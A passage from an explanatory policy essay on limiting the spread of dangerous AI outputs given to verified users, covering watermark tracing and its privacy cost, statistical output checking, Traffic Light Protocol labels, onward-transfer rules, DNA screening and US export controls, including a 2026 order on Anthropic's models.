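How the developer finds the text also matters. Suppose it scans a million public documents, ten of which contain leaked outputs. A test that wrongly flags 1% of innocent documents would produce about 10,000 false alarms. The strict test that named half of the sources and had a one-in-a-million error rate would identify about five real sources and one innocent person. Tracing is much safer when the developer already has good reason to think a particular text came from the programme. Even then, *Majority Bit-Aware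 Watermarking For Large Language Models* (2025) advises against using a watermark as the only evidence when the stakes are high.

### The privacy cost

To trace the rare harmful leak, a developer has to link every output to the person who received it. Fu and Russell give the example of somebody who uses a model to rephrase a text so that nobody recognises their style. A watermark in the new text could lead back to that person. In an access programme, it would lead to a verified legal name, which is worse for a whistleblower than a link to an anonymous account.

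People may later use a tracing system for purposes its designers didn't intend. Many colour laser printers print tiny yellow dots that identify the machine and the time of printing. Manufacturers developed them in the 1980s to calm fears about counterfeit money, and the public learned of them only in 2004. AI developers can at least avoid the secrecy by telling users that outputs are marked, as *Flip, Don't Shuffle* recommends.

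Stored conversations also attract legal demands. In *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), OpenAI objected to the newspaper's demand for 20 million private ChatGPT conversations. Police requests are uncommon. OpenAI's *Government requests for user data* lists 75 requests for content in the second half of 2025, not counting US national security requests. But Stanford CIS (2026) describes the child abuse case as a "reverse warrant", because the government started with the content and asked for the person's identity. Governments may try this more often as tracing becomes easier.

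Fu and Russell argue that watermarks, if developers disclose them properly, could replace the monitoring of every customer's requests. A developer would then investigate only when a suspicious text turned up. This may be less intrusive for ordinary users, but it is less attractive for dangerous capabilities, because monitoring can sometimes stop an attack before it happens, which tracing can't do.

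Developers can limit the damage by marking texts with random numbers and separately storing the list that links those numbers to names. They could require two people to approve each lookup, and delete entries when they are no longer needed. An entry for a text about a software flaw could be deleted some months after most users have installed the fix. A dangerous laboratory procedure has no such date, so the developer would have to keep the entry for as long as the procedure remained dangerous, or accept that it could not trace a late leak.

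## Can outputs be confined, or carry duties to the next holder?

Tracing helps only after somebody has leaked an output. To prevent leaks, a developer could keep verified users' work inside a closed system and check everything that leaves it. It could also attach duties to each output that bind everyone who receives it later. Other fields have long used both methods, though mostly for patient records, weapons technology and computer chips rather than AI outputs.

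### How statisticians check what leaves

Researchers who study tax or medical records pose a similar problem to verified users. They are usually honest and have permission to see the data, but a table they publish could still reveal something about a real person. Britain's Office for National Statistics and other data providers developed a framework called the Five Safes to deal with this. *The Five Safes* sets it out as questions about five things:

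- projects: is this an appropriate, lawful and ethical use of the data?
- people: will the users handle the data properly?
- data: could the data itself identify anyone?
- settings: does the place where people work limit misuse and mistakes?
- outputs: do the results give away anything confidential?

AI access programmes mostly assess projects and people, though Anthropic also restricts the setting by requiring Red Team users to use devices their organisation controls for the work. Except under the rules for firms with clients, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI requires anyone to check an individual output before passing it on.

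In the strictest data services, approved researchers work with records on a secure server and can take away only results that pass a check. According to *What is the Five Safes framework?*, staff check each result as if it were going into the public domain, because the other four Safes no longer apply once it leaves. If they judge it correctly, the result can be passed on repeatedly without exposing anyone, so they don't have to predict who will read it next.

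OpenSAFELY, a British platform for research on health records, shows how this works in practice. The Bennett Institute, the Oxford University group behind it, describes the steps in Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025):

1. The researcher looks at the results inside the secure system and removes anything that might identify a patient.
2. She fills in a form explaining what each file shows and what precautions she has taken.
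3. Two trained checkers grade each file as approved, approved subject to change, or rejected.
4. The files leave once both checkers approve. Otherwise she makes the changes and submits them again.

Until then, OpenSAFELY's *Requesting release of research outputs* prohibits researchers from sharing results by reading them aloud, copying them onto paper or letting somebody look over their shoulder. The server can't enforce those rules, so even this system relies on trust for anything small enough to remember.

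Data services don't rely on researchers to check their own outputs. In *Setting up output checking processes*, Green, Kendal and colleagues (2024) cite good evidence that researchers make mistakes or don't bother to check. But they found little evidence so far for another common argument for checking, that a breach through a research output would do great damage. Output checking is clearly workable, but it is less clear how much harm it has prevented.

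Checking outputs takes a modest amount of work. Between July 2021 and October 2022, OpenSAFELY's checkers received 447 requests and answered 91% of them within a week. In a sample of 75 reviews, about 95% took under half an hour, according to the Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023).

### The same check on an exploit

Suppose the developer gives the researcher from the earlier examples a closed workspace containing the restricted model, her company's code and a test copy of the product. She can run the exploit there but can't download it. To tell her colleague about the flaw, she writes a short report with only what he needs and submits it to two checkers, who consider what a stranger could do with it today. They might approve the proposed fix, ask her to delete the lines that would let someone rebuild the exploit, or reject the report.

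The right checkers are hard to find. The developer's staff understand the model, but they would see unrepaired flaws in customers' products, and some of those customers may be competitors. The customer's own staff know the product best but would be under pressure to approve. An independent body would avoid both problems, but it would need people who can recognise what is dangerous in an unfamiliar program. Those people are scarce, and most are already busy fixing flaws.

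The time required depends on how hard the outputs are to check. By November, Anthropic had sent 5,087 reports to open-source maintainers. If two checkers had each spent half an hour on every report, the work would have taken about 5,100 hours, or three people working full time for a year. Code is probably harder to check than a table, and at four hours per checker, the same reports would have taken about 24 people working full time for a year. A large developer could afford to hire that many people, unlike a volunteer project.

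The delay may be a bigger drawback than the salaries. OpenSAFELY now aims to respond within five working days, according to its *Review process for release requests*. A week's wait would lengthen a prompt fix from two weeks to three. If attackers need six months on average to find a flaw independently, there is about a 4% chance that they will find it during that extra week. An urgent queue would help, but every user has a reason to call their own report urgent.

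Checkers also have to remember what they have already released. If one table covers 50 patients and a later one covers the same group minus one person, anyone with both tables can subtract the second from the first and learn about that person. Someone could similarly assemble a laboratory procedure from several releases that each look harmless. A data service can compare new tables with old ones within one study, but an AI developer would have to compare releases across thousands of customers who know nothing about each other.

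The biggest mismatch is the standard that outputs must be safe to make public. A report on an unrepaired flaw doesn't meet it, so a strict checker would reject the report, yet the maintainers can't fix the flaw without it. The system therefore needs one exit for results that are safe for anyone and another for results that may go only to named people. Using the restricted exit means trusting the recipients again, which the statisticians' rule was supposed to avoid.

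### Releasing the fix and keeping the exploit

One way to keep restricted outputs from leaving the system is to have the model find the flaw, write an exploit to confirm it and produce a patch, then release only the patch. Anthropic's Claude Security works partly this way.

Attackers with a capable model can turn some published patches into exploits within hours. Releasing only the fix therefore works best for online services, which never have to publish the change, and worst for open-source programs, whose fixes are public before most people can install them.

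Maintainers also have good reasons to want the exploit. Many have more reports than they can handle, and an exploit helps them quickly tell real flaws from false alarms. They also need it to check that their fix works. Developers often add an automatic test to catch a flaw if someone reintroduces it, and that test usually contains the input that triggers the flaw. They can delay publishing the test for a few weeks after the fix, but they still need to write it.

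A maintainer could submit a proposed repair to a closed system, which would run the exploit against it and report only whether the attack still works. This would catch some incomplete repairs without giving anyone the exploit. But the system wouldn't explain why a repair failed, and a maintainer who has to guess might give up or ask for the details.

Biology has fewer fixes to release. The screening patches for DNA companies were one such fix, but most dangerous procedures have no equivalent that could be ready within weeks.

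### Selling the test instead of the model

An even stricter arrangement would prevent clients from operating the model. Its owner, perhaps a developer or a government agency, would run it against a client's network to imitate an attack by a hostile state, then tell the client what to repair. OpenAI's partners already sell managed services in which their own staff run the model. Under the stricter arrangement, only the owner would have access, so very few people would see the attack techniques.

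The client would still receive an output. A power company that learns how someone could break into its routers also learns how to break into the same routers at every other company that uses them. The owner could describe the weakness more vaguely, but that would make it harder to act on. The owner would also need to tell the router's manufacturer, so testing one client would often start an ordinary embargo.

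The arrangement also creates new risks. The client has to let an outsider attack systems it normally protects from everyone, and the owner builds up a list of flaws that spies would want. If the owner is a government, clients may worry that an intelligence agency will use the findings against others, or that a regulator will punish them for the flaws. If the owner is a company, it may charge more than small hospitals or water suppliers can pay, and these often have the weakest defences.

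Testing as a service therefore suits a few large organisations that can keep a report confidential and where an attack could do great harm. It would do little for the thousands of open-source projects waiting for someone to write a fix.

### Rules that travel

When a holder has to pass an output on, the next holder can be asked to accept the same duties. Developers' contracts mostly don't require this, but four existing rules do, in different ways.

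| Rule | Who has to follow it | Does it survive a second transfer? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic Light Protocol | People who agree to respect its labels | Yes, while the label stays attached | No legal force of its own |
| European data protection law | Organisations that handle personal data | Yes, through a new agreement or equivalent protection | Doesn't cover exploits or laboratory methods |
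| US guidance on synthetic DNA | Suppliers and users, voluntarily | Yes, if each holder checks the next | Covers the material, not the sequence written as text |
| US export rules | Anyone who holds a controlled item, in any country | Yes | Exempts most published information |

### Traffic lights

The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) is a set of labels that tell the recipients of security information how far they may share it. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the current version:

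- RED: only the individual recipients may have it.
- AMBER+STRICT: recipients may share it within their organisation with people who need to know.
- AMBER: they may also share it with clients who need to know.
- GREEN: they may share it with their community, but not publicly.
- CLEAR: they may share it with anyone.

If the researcher marked her exploit AMBER+STRICT, her colleague could discuss it with his team but would have to ask her before sending it to a supplier. If she agreed, the supplier would also have to respect the label. This is originator control without the software, and it takes almost no effort to use. A developer could have its model print a suitable label on every exploit.

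TLP depends on the label reaching the next person. Someone who retypes the finding or mentions it in conversation may omit the label, and the next holder may then be as unaware of any restriction as the forum user in the PHP case. The categories can also be broader than they look. If nobody has defined the "community" for a GREEN document, FIRST says to assume it means the whole cybersecurity community, which includes some people who would willingly write an exploit.

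Nobody seems to have measured how often recipients obey the labels. Security teams have used them for about two decades, which suggests that they find them useful. Someone who ignores a label may stop receiving warnings, which is a real penalty for a company that depends on them but matters much less to a person who received one message by chance.

### Onward transfer in data protection

European data protection law already uses the phrase "onward transfer". Companies often send personal data out of the European Union under standard clauses written by the European Commission. The recipient may not pass the data to a third party outside the EU unless that party also accepts the clauses or an exception applies, such as when the third party's country has rules that the Commission considers adequate. A third party that accepts the clauses then has the same duty.

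The clauses also let the people described in the data enforce many of the terms, although they never signed the contract. OpenAI's general agreement excludes such rights. A developer could copy the European approach and let victims bring a claim against a customer who carelessly passed on an exploit, if they can trace it to that customer.

Regulators do enforce the transfer rules. Ireland's data protection authority fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States. It fined TikTok €530 million in 2025, mostly because staff in China could view European users' data remotely. But both cases concern data moving within one corporate group, so they offer little evidence of whether the third or fourth unrelated company in a chain keeps its promises.

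The older Safe Harbor scheme gives some reason for doubt. American companies certified that they would follow European-style principles, including one on onward transfer. In 2008 the consultancy Galexia examined the 1,597 organisations on the official list and found that only 348 met the scheme's most basic requirements. The review mostly concerned public promises about handling complaints, which are much easier to check than what a company does with data after sharing it.

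These rules cover only information about people, so they might apply to a company that passed on a home address a model had found, but not to the exploit. They also exempt purely personal activity, so a friend who gives the address to another friend has no duty under them.

### Passing on synthetic DNA

Laboratories order custom DNA from commercial suppliers and often share it. In 2023 the US health department published voluntary guidance asking suppliers to screen orders for "sequences of concern", such as those that help make a microbe dangerous. The guidance also asks anyone who passes on this kind of DNA to make sure that the next person has a legitimate use for it and to keep a record. If everybody complies, the check repeats at each transfer. For a short list of especially dangerous agents, American law requires government approval before one registered laboratory sends material to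 another. This requirement also covers DNA that can produce certain viruses.

There is very little evidence about compliance when laboratories pass material to each other, but the first sale is easier to test. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. A busy scientist giving a tube to a visitor will probably miss more than these companies, which screen orders as part of their business.

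The guidance covers DNA but not a text file containing its sequence, which is what a model would produce. This gap is less serious because the DNA has to be made before anyone can use it, and most people would need a supplier for that. The supplier can check the order however many times the file has changed hands. Machines that make DNA in the user's own laboratory will weaken this protection unless they screen sequences too. Exploits have no similar checkpoint, because a computer can run one regardless of who is using it.

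### Export rules that follow the item

American export law creates the strongest duties of the four. The Commerce Department may require a licence to send a controlled item abroad, to re-export it from one foreign country to another, or to give it to a new user within the same foreign country. It also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). This rule doesn't apply to permanent residents.

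Under a rule on AI chips that took effect on 19 November 2026, duties follow the chip to whoever holds it. The rule applies to later changes of use even if the current holder had no part in the original sale, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. This is practical for chips, which someone has to manufacture, ship and plug in, but much less so for a few lines of text.

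Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing law covers some AI outputs because its definitions depend on what the information is for, not on who or what wrote it. The Law Reform Institute asked models from four American developers straightforward questions about military equipment. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category. The testers didn't build anything to check the answers.

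On this reading, the developer is the exporter when a foreign user receives a controlled answer. When a verified user forwards the answer abroad, she presumably becomes the exporter, as an engineer does when emailing drawings to an overseas factory. She may well not know this, because deciding whether information is controlled can take an expert hours, and the result depends on the recipient's nationality and location. Just Security gives the example of information that may need no licence for a Canadian in Canada but be completely off limits for a Russian in Russia.

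Most published information is exempt, but an answer written for one user isn't published, so emailing it to a single foreign colleague could require a licence. If the user instead posted the answer where anyone could read it without restrictions, it might fall outside the commercial rules altogether. Those rules are meant to keep technology from particular people, and they serve little purpose once everyone has it.

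There is an important exception for exploits. In 2013 the 41 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, agreed to control technology for developing "intrusion software". Security researchers objected that the control would stop them from reporting flaws across borders, and in 2015 HP withdrew from a hacking contest in Japan because of the legal complications. In 2017 the countries exempted technology shared for vulnerability disclosure or incident response, and the United States later adopted the exemption. The duty now depends on why someone passes the information on, so the exemption would probably cover the researcher's email to a foreign colleague who repairs the product, but not a sale to a secretive broker.

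Prosecutors sometimes enforce these duties against people who were themselves authorized to have the information. John Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, worked on an Air Force project to improve drones and shared controlled data with Chinese and Iranian graduate students. A jury convicted him in 2008, and he received a four-year prison sentence. Nobody knows how many similar transfers went unnoticed.

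The broadest test of confinement went badly. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how knowledge spread anyway through academic papers and open-source software, and how the government had largely given up by 2000. The export rules didn't restrict printed books, so supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its code, carried the books to Europe and scanned them.

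### Did the June 2026 controls reach outputs?

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to obtain a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (Bloomberg, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick feared that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would get the models, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic couldn't quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

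In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes three things the government might have been controlling: the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), its dangerous outputs, and any use of the running model. The weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer sends a prompt, so controlling them alone wouldn't affect ordinary users. Rozenshtein thinks the government was clearly worried about outputs that could help with cyberattacks, and that some of these arguably count as controlled technology.

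But Lutnick's order restricted access to the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he named the models, didn't mention individual outputs, and didn't identify any controlled item that the outputs would help someone make. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reads the order more narrowly, suggesting that officials were concerned about the models' offensive abilities and weren't claiming authority over AI models in general. That reading would explain why officials chose these two models, but not what users should do with an answer they already had.

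Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Suppose an American at one of these organisations used the model to write an exploit and emailed it to a supplier in France. The supplier couldn't use Mythos, but the published wording of the order didn't stop him from receiving the exploit. Only the ordinary rules on intrusion software might have applied, and they would have applied equally to an exploit written by hand.

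Even the restriction on access rested on uncertain authority. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export, and that a bill to change this was still before Congress. The government's best reply is probably that users can distill a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because people can also work out source code from a compiled program, with difficulty, yet the deemed-export rule covers source code and not compiled programs.

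That last distinction makes sense for protecting trade secrets, but it works poorly for exploits. Giving a foreign colleague in Texas the source code might be a deemed export, while giving him the compiled version would not be, even though he could use either in an attack.

No court settled any of this. An American legal technology company with staff in Canada sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. By 1 July, Lutnick had withdrawn the controls on both models. The department's November rule concerns remote access to advanced chips and servers, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced, and it formally deleted the control category for model weights. American regulators had claimed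 authority over the chips, the weights and the running model at different times, but had still issued no rule specifically about model outputs.

### Who pays for the restrictions

The June order did most of its visible damage to people it wasn't aimed at. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses that had built the models into their work stopped mid-task. More than 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, and CEPA, a Washington think tank, argued that a measure against hackers had hurt defenders. A rule on outputs would have been less drastic because Anthropic could have kept the models running, but it would have made thousands of users responsible for judging each recipient.

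A licence requirement for reporting flaws would be hardest on open-source projects. Their maintainers often live in several countries, and some contribute under pseudonyms, so a researcher may not know the nationality of the person fixing the flaw she found. If she needed a licence first, she might report it only to companies with lawyers, and projects that depend on volunteers would wait longest to hear about it.

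Open-source licences also limit how far duties can pass from one holder to the next. They let everyone who receives the software copy it and pass it on, and many forbid adding restrictions. Maintainers can discuss a fix privately before they release it, but they can't publish it and then require each reader to keep quiet, so any duties passed on with the fix have to end when it is released.

If researchers had to send every finding through a checker chosen by the developer before publishing, the developer could delay results that embarrassed it. Data services reduce this danger by telling checkers to assess only confidentiality, not the quality of the research. An AI developer could adopt the same limit and let an outside body hear appeals, which would be fairer but slower.

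For an unrepaired software flaw, a label with an end date seems the best compromise. It gives honest recipients clear instructions, lets them warn the people who can help, and expires when the fix comes out. It won't stop anyone who wants to ignore it. A closed workspace with checked outputs offers more protection, but it is easier to justify for a few dangerous biological procedures than for thousands of bugs, because far fewer people need those procedures urgently.
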